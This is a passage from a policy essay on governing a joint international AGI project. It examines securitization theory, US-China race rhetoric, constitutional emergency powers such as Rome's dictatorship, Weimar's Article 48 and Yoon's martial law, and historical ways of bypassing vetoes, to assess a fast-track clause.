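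Critics have long complained that the theory is vague about the audience. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that acceptance depends on the speaker's standing, the circumstances and what the audience already fears. He also separated moral support from formal support, which only a body with the power to decide can give. Colin Powell's speech on Iraq illustrates the difference. The Security Council, which he was addressing, did not accept his case and never voted to authorise the invasion. But Congress had given its formal support four months before the speech, and the war went ahead.

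Another approach is to judge a securitization by conduct, which is much easier to observe than opinions. It succeeds if somebody names a threat, somebody acts differently, and the people acting cite that threat as their reason. But it would still count as successful if a government overrode its partners' objections, so the test is of little use to partners who want to know whether anyone needed their consent.

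### Floyd's conditions, applied to a breakout

Most writers on securitization distrust it, but Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, argues that it is sometimes permissible, for instance against a highly lethal infectious disease. She adapts just war theory into five conditions for starting a securitization:

1. *Just reason.* There must be an objective threat, of sufficiently high probability, to the survival or essential character of something. A real breakout might qualify. An honest false alarm would not, however sincerely the analysts believed it. Floyd's summary gives no figure for "sufficiently high", and a board might reasonably doubt that a warning with a 17% chance of being true is enough.
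2. *Just referent.* The threatened thing must be worth defending, which Floyd judges by basic human needs. The members' populations pass easily. A political order passes only if it also respects the needs of outsiders, so a project that planned to dominate other countries with its AGI would have a weak claim.
3. *Right intention.* The speaker must sincerely mean to protect the thing it named. A member that invokes the rival in order to escape its partners' vetoes fails this condition even if the rival turns out to be close.
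4. *Proportionality.* The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and only the good named in the just reason counts. Members could not add the profits or prestige of finishing first.
5. *Chance of success.* Emergency action must be more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

A board that applied the last two conditions separately could still choose badly. Suppose it has one warning, so the chance of a breakout is 17.4%. Using the numbers from the break-even calculation, speeding up prevents 5.2 points of expected harm and adds 5 points of accident risk, so it is barely proportionate. It is also more likely to succeed than tighter security and chip controls, with a 50% chance of working compared with 30%. But those measures would prevent 3.1 points of expected harm with no added accident risk, while speeding up has a net benefit of only 0.2 points.

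Floyd's rules for conduct should rule out this mistake, because they require measures that risk the least overall harm. The measures must also address only the threat that justified them and respect a limited set of human rights. Alarm about a rival's cyber capability could not justify rewriting the members' profit shares, and an attack on a data centre would have to avoid harming the night staff.

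When the threat has passed, emergency measures must end at once, ideally with a public declaration and some repair of the damage. In a joint project, that would mean restoring the vetoes and running the skipped tests. By this standard, the Manhattan Project needed a new justification once its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb.

Meeting the conditions only makes emergency action permissible. Floyd thinks it becomes a duty when ordinary politics has failed, so until then an ally could agree that every condition held and still vote for another week of talks without doing anything wrong.

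The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd, doubts that anyone would use such a list in a crisis, when people are anxious and excited and the speaker insists there is no time. Speakers also often deny that they are securitizing anything. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that the theory does not address how hard it is to judge whether a threat is real. For a treaty, the most serious gap is that Floyd deliberately leaves out legitimate authority, a standard requirement of just war theory, because groups other than states can securitize too. Members of a joint project would disagree about who has the authority to declare the emergency.

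### American statements about a race with China

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reports that the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission called the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the "first mover" and that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies. The commission compared the programme to a wartime project, but asking Congress to fund a programme is ordinary politics.

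President Trump made the same comparison a year later, when he launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. His order, in the Federal Register (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It put the Energy Department in charge of building an AI platform to train scientific models on federal data, as COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’* explains. An executive order instructs agencies and needs nobody's consent, so its audience had little to accept or refuse. But the language also reached an audience abroad. People's Daily's *China's blueprint for global AI governance* presents the order as a step towards consolidating American dominance, and supports China's proposal for a world AI organisation with equal participation for all countries.

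The closest real case of race language holding up a safety review came on 21 May 2026, when Trump postponed an order on advanced AI models hours before the signing ceremony. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Under the draft, developers would have voluntarily given the government their models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* cites a report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had pushed for the delay.

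The postponement lasted less than two weeks. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that by 2 June a new order asked companies for up to 30 days. This cut the longest review period by two thirds, but Trump never said which parts of the draft he disliked, so the argument about China may not have been the reason.

The commission wanted to hurry because the two countries were level, and Trump wanted to avoid delay because the United States was ahead. If being level and being ahead are both reasons to hurry, a member's use of race language doesn't show how close the rival is. A fast-track clause is supposed to apply only when the rival is close, so the board would have to ask for an estimate of the lead.

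Companies were talking this way before governments were. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice on the government's AI plan, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That advice, according to Transformer, mentions China more than 30 times to support requests that include faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Zuckerberg still stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in August 2026.

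### Uncontrolled AI as the emergency

A month later, several heads of AI companies described a different emergency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, as did the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei saw AI itself as the danger, and he wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments.

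Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" made him sound less cautious than Xi Jinping.

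Some people have made both claims. In 2024 Amodei wanted allied democracies to scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". VOA reports that on 22 November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about humanity losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

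Wang and Amodei may simply have changed their minds as the technology advanced. But a leading developer could also gain from a slowdown that held back its competitors, so commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about both claims. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* raises another objection, that talk of hypothetical future systems draws attention and regulation away from harm AI is already doing.

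| Speaker and date | Audience | Thing under threat | Measure sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Congress | American power relative to China's | A publicly funded AGI programme |
| Trump, November 2025 | Federal agencies and the public | American technological dominance | A national AI platform for science |
| Trump, May 2026 | The public and AI companies | The American lead over China | Postponing a review of new models |
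| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Policymakers and the public | American innovation | Faster American development, slower rivals |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies and governments | Human control of AI | Outside evaluators and a slower pace |
| Ansari, November 2026 | Congress and the public | Human control of AI | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence |

In most of the race statements, the thing under threat is a lead or a dominant position. Under Floyd's conditions, losing a lead would justify emergency measures only if it endangered a society's survival or essential character, and the speakers seldom explain how it would. Amodei and Ansari name a danger that would plainly qualify, but they still have to show that it is probable enough.

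Fear of uncontrolled AI could also lead a member of a joint project to bypass the votes and use its kill switch if it thought the project's own model was becoming dangerous. Engineers could restart the data centre later, but if a rival really is close, the project may never make up the lost time.

### Whether China is in the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race talk from those of an actual race, and warned that developers might cut corners. In a chapter quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a similar argument, that the real race to AGI is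 mostly between American companies.

The evidence that China isn't racing to AGI comes mainly from what it publishes and how it spends. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that in the five-year plan of March 2026 China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state programme would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

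Others reply that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said that they are pursuing AGI. Rhodium Group sees American controls and Chinese retaliation reinforcing each other, so a race that began partly as rhetoric could become real.

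Both sides can be largely right. Chinese companies compete hard and are only months behind, but there is little public evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme could exist even though published plans don't mention AGI. General rivalry isn't evidence of one, so a board facing an alarm would need evidence about a particular system.

Some people want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the country "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead this way. A joint project would depend less on Washington's concern for safety than a national one, because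 allies could use their vetoes to insist on the extra safety work. A clause that suspended those vetoes whenever a rival neared dangerous capability would remove that advantage.

### What surveys show

No published experiment appears to have tested whether race language makes people more willing to drop AI safeguards. The closest is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 American adults different arguments about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military spending on AI and cooperation with China, but not about safety tests. The arguments had little effect, except for a warning about the dangers of an arms race, which lowered support for military spending.

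Polls suggest that many Americans accept the race argument but don't see it as a reason to abandon caution. In a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, only 22% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also finds that the public broadly shares the White House's view that AI is a competitive race. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. TIME reports a poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured caution over racing ahead.

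These respondents had no particular reason to hurry, and their views might change if a president announced that a rival was three months from a decisive weapon. To test this, researchers could tell some respondents that the rival is three months away and others that it is two years away, then ask both groups whether to skip ten weeks of safety tests.

### The audience inside a joint project

Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States can enlarge a training run without persuading anyone, but under the main proposal it needs the support of at least five other founders to deploy a model early. A clause that let one member declare an emergency would remove the need to persuade them. If the clause instead kept the vote but gave delegates only a day to cast it, they would have little time to question the case for acting.

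Founders who agree about the threat may still disagree about how to respond. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and argues that how governments respond to a securitized threat depends on their own institutions. Two founders might both accept that the rival is close, but one might want to deploy the model while the other wants to cut off chips.

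Citizens of the member countries would probably hear about the alarm after the decision, since the evidence would be secret. They would have more influence at the start, when parliaments debated the treaty and could refuse to ratify it unless the clause was removed. After an emergency, they could vote out a government that had accepted a false alarm, but by then it might be too late to reverse what the project had done.

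The technical staff have no vote, but the project can't deploy anything without them. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any of them could halt a training run. They know better than the delegates what the remaining tests are for, but they know only what the intelligence office chooses to tell them about the rival. They may also want to finish what they started, as most of Rotblat's colleagues did at Los Alamos. The treaty could require the head of testing to tell the delegates, before they vote, which dangers the skipped tests were meant to detect. The delegates would then have the staff's knowledge without relying on them to rebel.

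## Constitutional emergency powers and how they have been abused

Founders who want to limit a fast-track clause could start with national constitutions, whose drafters have tried for more than two centuries to let someone act quickly in a crisis without tempting that person to invent a crisis or keep the power afterwards. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine in ten countries now have emergency provisions in their constitutions, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

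### The four questions

Every emergency constitution has to settle who declares the emergency, who then holds the extra power, what that power covers, and when it ends. Bjørnskov and Voigt list six questions by separating out the conditions for a declaration and the body that checks whether emergency measures are legal. In practice, the conditions belong with the question of who declares, because somebody has to decide whether they hold. The checking body matters only if it can narrow the power or end it, so it belongs with the last two questions.

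Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. Over the same period, the share that required another body's approval rose more slowly, from 44% to 56%. Drafters have paid less attention to how emergencies end. In 2017, only 36% of constitutions both set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to extend it.

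At least one proposal for an international AGI body answers most of these questions. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) would let the chair of an executive council and two deputies jointly approve emergency action. The council could shut down dangerous systems, restrict computing power worldwide or impose emergency patches. The full council would review the action within 48 hours. It could also pass emergency measures by two thirds of the "available" members instead of by consensus, with a review within seven days. These powers are mostly for stopping AI, which makes them safer than a power to deploy it. But the same council would both declare the emergency and use the powers, and the emergency rules set no date for measures to lapse.

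### The Roman dictatorship

Roman voters chose two consuls each year, and each could block the other. In a war or a revolt, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, whom neither consul could block. The dictator took power for a stated task and for six months at most, and many resigned sooner. Naming a dictator therefore suspended the consuls' veto, as a fast-track clause would suspend vetoes in a joint AGI project.

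A Roman consul who named a dictator put another man above himself, so he had little reason to declare an emergency that didn't exist. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats the separation between declaring an emergency and using emergency powers as central to the Roman model. It contrasts this with a legislative model, in which parliament grants the government temporary powers by statute and monitors their use. Established democracies have mostly preferred statutes since the Second World War.

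A joint project could copy Rome by letting the United States declare an emergency but giving the emergency powers to a director from another founding country. An American government that sincerely feared the rival might accept this, but one that wanted to be rid of its partners would gain nothing by declaring an emergency. However, the director would depend on American intelligence and data centres. Alternatively, the allies could declare the emergency and the United States could use the powers. That would prevent most invented emergencies, but the allies could refuse to declare a real one if they doubted the report of it.

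The Roman rules held for about three centuries, as far as the reliable records show. Then Sulla captured Rome with his army and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A six-month limit works only if someone can remove a dictator who exceeds it, and both men had soldiers who were more loyal to them than to the Republic.

### Schmitt's objection

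The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that no rule can state in advance when an emergency exists or what it will require, because legal rules assume normal conditions and a true emergency is a situation that nobody foresaw when writing them. In his view, a constitution can at most name the person who decides, and that person is in effect above the law. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). Alexander Hamilton argued from a similar premise in 1787, when he opposed constitutional limits on the power to defend a nation because nobody can foresee every danger to it.

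The premise is plausible for AI, but people can set procedural limits without predicting the emergency. The Romans limited dictators to six months in office without knowing who would attack them, and the partners in a joint project can require a second signature without knowing what the rival will build.

In most real emergencies, governments make a great deal of new law, because officials who must suddenly do something different need instructions. Schmitt instead pictured an emergency as a moment when law stops. Governments also tend to introduce emergency powers over weeks or months, which leaves time for votes.

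*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides thinkers into those who want the law to provide for emergencies and those who think a government must sometimes act outside it, and traces both camps through several national traditions. Thomas Jefferson belonged to the second camp. He thought that an official might have to break the law to save the country, but should then admit it and accept the public's judgment. This approach keeps the exception out of the constitution, but it depends on a public that is able to judge.

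Schmitt's remark is more useful to the founders as a description of who holds power in a crisis. Whatever the treaty says, that is whoever can run the machines. No single government can decide on the exception while the divided encryption key works, but the United States can decide alone if it can bypass the key.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. He both declared the emergency and used the power. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel his measures by a simple majority. The drafters left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

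Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution more than 130 times, and it helped the republic survive the uprisings and hyperinflation of 1923. But in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected the government's budget plans, President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg used another article to dissolve the Reichstag, then issued a new version of the decree while there was no parliament to object. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

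The usual counts show how quickly decrees replaced laws:

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

Article 48 was only one cause of this. The deputies could not agree on a government, and the Social Democrats tolerated rule by decree partly because they feared that another election would help the Nazis. But the article reduced the need to find a majority. A project that could always deploy by emergency order would likewise have less reason to settle its members' disagreements about safety.

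On 28 February 1933, a day after an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended the seven rights "until further notice". The government falsely presented the fire as the start of a Communist uprising, and the police arrested thousands of Communists, including deputies. In March the Reichstag met without the Communist deputies and passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The February decree stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but by then every deputy owed his seat to the Nazis, and the Reichstag renewed it.

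Both the vote to cancel and the expiry date failed because the government could change who was voting. A fast-track clause should therefore not let anyone expel a member, alter voting shares or disable a kill switch during an emergency. National drafters have been slow to add such protections. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that no emergency constitution from before 1950 explicitly banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency, and only 15% did so by 2017.

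### France in 1961

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. De Gaulle invoked Article 16 of the constitution on 23 April. Article 16 gives the president sweeping powers if there is a grave and immediate threat to the nation and its institutions can no longer function normally. The revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers for more than five months, until 29 September.

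By May 1961 France's institutions were working again, so one of the two conditions for using Article 16 no longer held. De Gaulle's supporters could point out that the danger had not passed, since a secret organisation of opponents of Algerian independence was setting off bombs and tried to kill him in September. Parliament sat throughout and the president could not dissolve it, but it could end the emergency only by removing him. In March 1962 France's highest administrative court ruled that it could not review his decision to invoke the article.

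De Gaulle eventually gave up the powers voluntarily. Since a 2008 reform, sixty members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions for using them still hold. After 60 days, the council must examine the question even if no one asks. It publishes an opinion but can't end the emergency. A similar review in a joint project would help with a false alarm raised by mistake but would do little against a fabricated one.

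### South Korea in 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television late on 3 December 2024. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that he called the opposition, which controlled the legislature, "anti-state" forces that were paralysing the government. The opposition could overrule him, because the constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly's members require the president to end martial law. Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly, but enough lawmakers got past them to hold a vote, and all 190 who took part voted to lift martial law. Yoon's cabinet did so before dawn.

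South Korea's constitution also requires a cabinet meeting before a declaration of martial law, but this check failed. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon summoned 11 ministers, several of whom testified that he told them his decision instead of asking for their views. He either failed to call nine others or notified them too late. The Supreme Court later found that the meeting had been little more than a formality, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. Unlike the lawmakers, the ministers owed Yoon their jobs. If a project relied on its own senior staff to confirm an emergency, their meeting would probably be a formality too. Christoph's rule of two thirds of the "available" members also leaves room for a leader to choose who is available.

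The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 because his decree lacked legal grounds and he had not followed the required procedure. In February 2026 another court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) says the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against him, partly for denying ministers their right to deliberate. On 19 November it again called the declaration unconstitutional, but voted nine to three to overturn the former prime minister's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he called the cabinet meeting to help Yoon.

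The vote took a few hours, but the first final criminal verdict against Yoon took 19 months. A project facing a rival that might be three months from a dangerous capability would need a check that works as fast as the vote did. Its delegates would also need a way to vote that no single government can physically obstruct.

### American emergencies that outlast their causes

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and under the original Act Congress could end one sooner by a simple majority in each house. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way without sending the president a bill to sign. Congress amended the Act accordingly. The president can now veto a resolution to end his own emergency, and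 because overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses, he can keep the emergency going with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators.

In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds required. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress did end the pandemic emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

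A yearly deadline does little to limit an emergency if the person who benefits from it can extend it with a notice. In the Intelsat for AGI plan, an emergency that lasted until members voted to end it would be even harder to stop, because the United States holds 52% of the votes and no motion can pass against it. Automatic expiry would force the emergency's supporters to win a vote to continue it, but the United States could win that vote by itself if an ordinary majority were enough.

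### Whether stronger clauses lead to more emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt have built an index of emergency powers from 351 past and present constitutions. One half measures how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve it and how many situations qualify. The other half measures the powers a government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, censoring the press or taking property. Each half runs from 0, for the tightest limits, to 1, for none. Overall, Ghana's 1957 constitution scores 0.14 and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so one can learn little about how free a country is from its written limits.

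Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that countries that make it easy to declare an emergency do so more often for natural disasters, but not for political turmoil. An alarm about an AI rival is closer to political turmoil, because people dispute whether the threat exists. Making a veto-suspension clause harder to invoke might therefore prevent fewer false alarms than its drafters hoped. The finding concerns how easy it is to declare an emergency, so it doesn't establish that leaders use a clause more often when it gives them more power.

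Countries with no emergency clause declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with one. This supports the argument that leaving the power out of a treaty doesn't prevent its use. But the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups of countries, and there may be many.

There is better evidence that governments behave worse under constitutions with generous emergency clauses. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that the more a constitution favours the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of a given severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to call. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries,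 found that terrorist attacks made an emergency more likely, and that the emergency was usually followed by substantially more repression. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, which could mean that emergencies don't work or that governments declare them where they expect more violence.

A government can also provoke a crisis. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which covers 147 constitutions, argues that emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite one. To separate cause from effect, it uses the level of detail in each constitution, which should affect the risk of war only through the strength of the emergency powers. In a joint project, a member could provoke the rival into rushing, for instance by sabotaging its chips, and then truthfully report that the rival was rushing. Auditors who checked only whether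 the member had described its evidence honestly would find nothing wrong.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, or 13%, as unlawful. This rate is not comparable with the earlier limit of five extra mistaken uses for each extra justified one, because a lawful declaration can be unnecessary and a government can break the law while responding to a real flood. Nobody has a comparable figure for needless emergencies.

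Extra approvals don't always help. Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergency declarations where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because leaders are more likely to bypass a check that is hard to satisfy. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that more permissive clauses and, surprisingly, a stronger rule of law both contributed to a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic.

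### Emergencies and democratic decline

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) reported that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75%. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 7%.

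The first edition calls emergencies a symptom of democratic decline and says they may also speed it up. These two roles are hard to separate because crises can both prompt emergencies and erode democracy. Suppose that emergencies do no harm, and that a democracy has an 8% chance of eroding in a crisis year and a 3% chance in a calm one. Suppose also that one year in ten is a crisis year, and that governments declare emergencies in 60% of crisis years and 6% of calm ones. The chance of erosion would then be 5.6% in years with an emergency and 3.2% in years without one, a 75% increase even though emergencies had no effect. Researchers can adjust for crises that they can measure, but a leader who already plans to dismantle the courts may declare an emergency as part of that plan.

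*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might harm a democracy and tentatively concludes that the growth of a repressive state and the damage to democratic politics matter more than emergency powers. So Lührmann and Rooney's figure is a good reason to distrust a government that asks for emergency powers, but the founders can't use it to estimate how much harm their clause would do.

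### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergencies harder to extend the longer they last. The president could act alone for about a week after a major terrorist attack. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of Congress voted to continue it for two months. Further two-month renewals would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% each time after that. A small minority could therefore end a long emergency but could not block a short one. In South Africa's milder version, parliament can first extend an emergency by a simple majority but needs 60% for later extensions.

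Under Intelsat for AGI, the effect depends on whether the treaty counts votes as a share of all 100 points or only of the 67 held by those who can still vote, which are the United States with 52 and the allies with 15.

| Renewal | Share needed | Extra points the US needs out of 100 | Extra points the US needs out of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | over 50% | none | none |
| Second | 60% | 8 | none |
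| Third | 70% | 18 | none |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 28 | 1.6 |

With 100 points, the rising majorities work roughly as Ackerman intended. The United States needs about half of its allies' votes after two months, and after four months it needs some newer members' votes even if all eight allies support it. With 67 points, the United States could continue the emergency alone for more than six months, twice as long as the rival in the alarm supposedly needs. After that, it would need only one or two allies.

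The project could count founders instead. Successive renewals might need five, six, seven and then eight of the nine, so five founders could block the first renewal and two could block the fourth. From the third renewal on, extending the emergency would take more founders than approving an ordinary deployment, which needs six. Members would then have a reason to return to the normal procedure, which an emergency rule should encourage.

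The intervals would have to be much shorter than Ackerman's, perhaps three days for the first period and two weeks for each later one. The treaty would also have to treat a second declaration about the same rival as a renewal. Otherwise, a member could return to the lowest threshold by declaring a new emergency. Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack doesn't suit a breakout, where members want to act before the harm occurs, so the founders would need some other condition for starting the first period, perhaps a measurable one.

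### What does not carry over to an AGI project

South Korea's lawmakers were able to overturn martial law partly because Yoon announced it on television. Citizens and journalists went to the Assembly at once, and judges later had a public record to examine. A joint project would probably declare its emergency in a secure room, with no crowd or reporters outside.

The founders could create some substitutes. Christoph proposes a tribunal of nine judges that would hear urgent safety disputes within 48 hours. The judges would need clearance to see the evidence, and the parties would have to obey their rulings. Christoph would also let the executive council impose provisional measures while a case was pending, so a council that had declared a false emergency could keep acting during the hearing.

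Even a prompt ruling may come too late, because some temporary powers have permanent results. Yoon's decree left South Korea with a political crisis, but ordinary law applied again once the cabinet lifted it. In contrast, the Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Similarly, a project that released its weights during an emergency could not get them back by refusing to renew the emergency. Expiry dates and rising majorities for renewal can limit powers that members use continuously, such as extra computing power or a relaxed testing schedule, but members have to vote on a release of weights or an airstrike before it happens.

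## How alliances and international bodies have got round vetoes

A government can leave a treaty more easily than people can leave their national constitution, so international bodies have usually tried to get past a veto without driving out the member that holds it. Sometimes a strong partner ignores the veto. In other cases, the members move the decision to another body or find a legal basis that needs fewer votes. A treaty can also reverse the veto, so that a member can use it to protect an action rather than block one, or delay the veto until after somebody has acted.

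### Ignoring the veto: the Quebec Agreement

In August 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives speed as a reason for pooling and notes that the United States was bearing far more of the cost. The second article barred each country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, so Britain, the junior partner, had a veto over the project's most important decision.

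Britain never tried to use its veto. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, its representative told the joint committee overseeing the work that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill had approved this without consulting his cabinet. A note in the US State Department's published records confirms that the agreement between the two countries required British consent. But the Americans held the bombs and the aircraft, so Britain probably could not have stopped them.

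In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. US State Department records show that after Roosevelt died, the responsible officials in Washington had no authenticated copy of this promise and had to ask the British for one. In late 1945 negotiators drafted a replacement for the Quebec Agreement that would have required only consultation before using the bomb, but the governments never adopted it. In August 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets; most of its members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Senior senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and were appalled. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for limited technical information, and let the United States have more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo.

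The United States technically kept the consent rule, since it never dropped a bomb against Britain's wishes. But it abandoned the collaboration that had made the rule worth having, then got Britain to give up the rule for little in return. The loss of collaboration led to a second Western bomb programme. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own weapon and tested one in 1952, although its leaders might have wanted one for prestige anyway. Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950, after President Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under consideration. Truman privately assured him that the United States would consult Britain first, but would not put this in writing.

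Suppose Washington acts on its disputed three-month warning and decides to deploy the joint project's model while four allies still want to finish the tests. With their kill switches and parts of the encryption key, these allies would be better placed than Britain was. But the United States removed Britain's veto in peacetime, when Britain needed help, rather than in a crisis. A founder short of money or chips might likewise hand over its part of the key for cheap access to models, years before any alarm. The treaty could forbid such transfers unless every founder agreed.

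### Moving the decision: Uniting for Peace

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its decisions. In June 1950 the Council could call for the defence of South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began blocking resolutions. The United States then proposed to move disputes blocked by a veto to the General Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly adopted the plan, called Uniting for Peace, on 3 November by 52 votes to 5.

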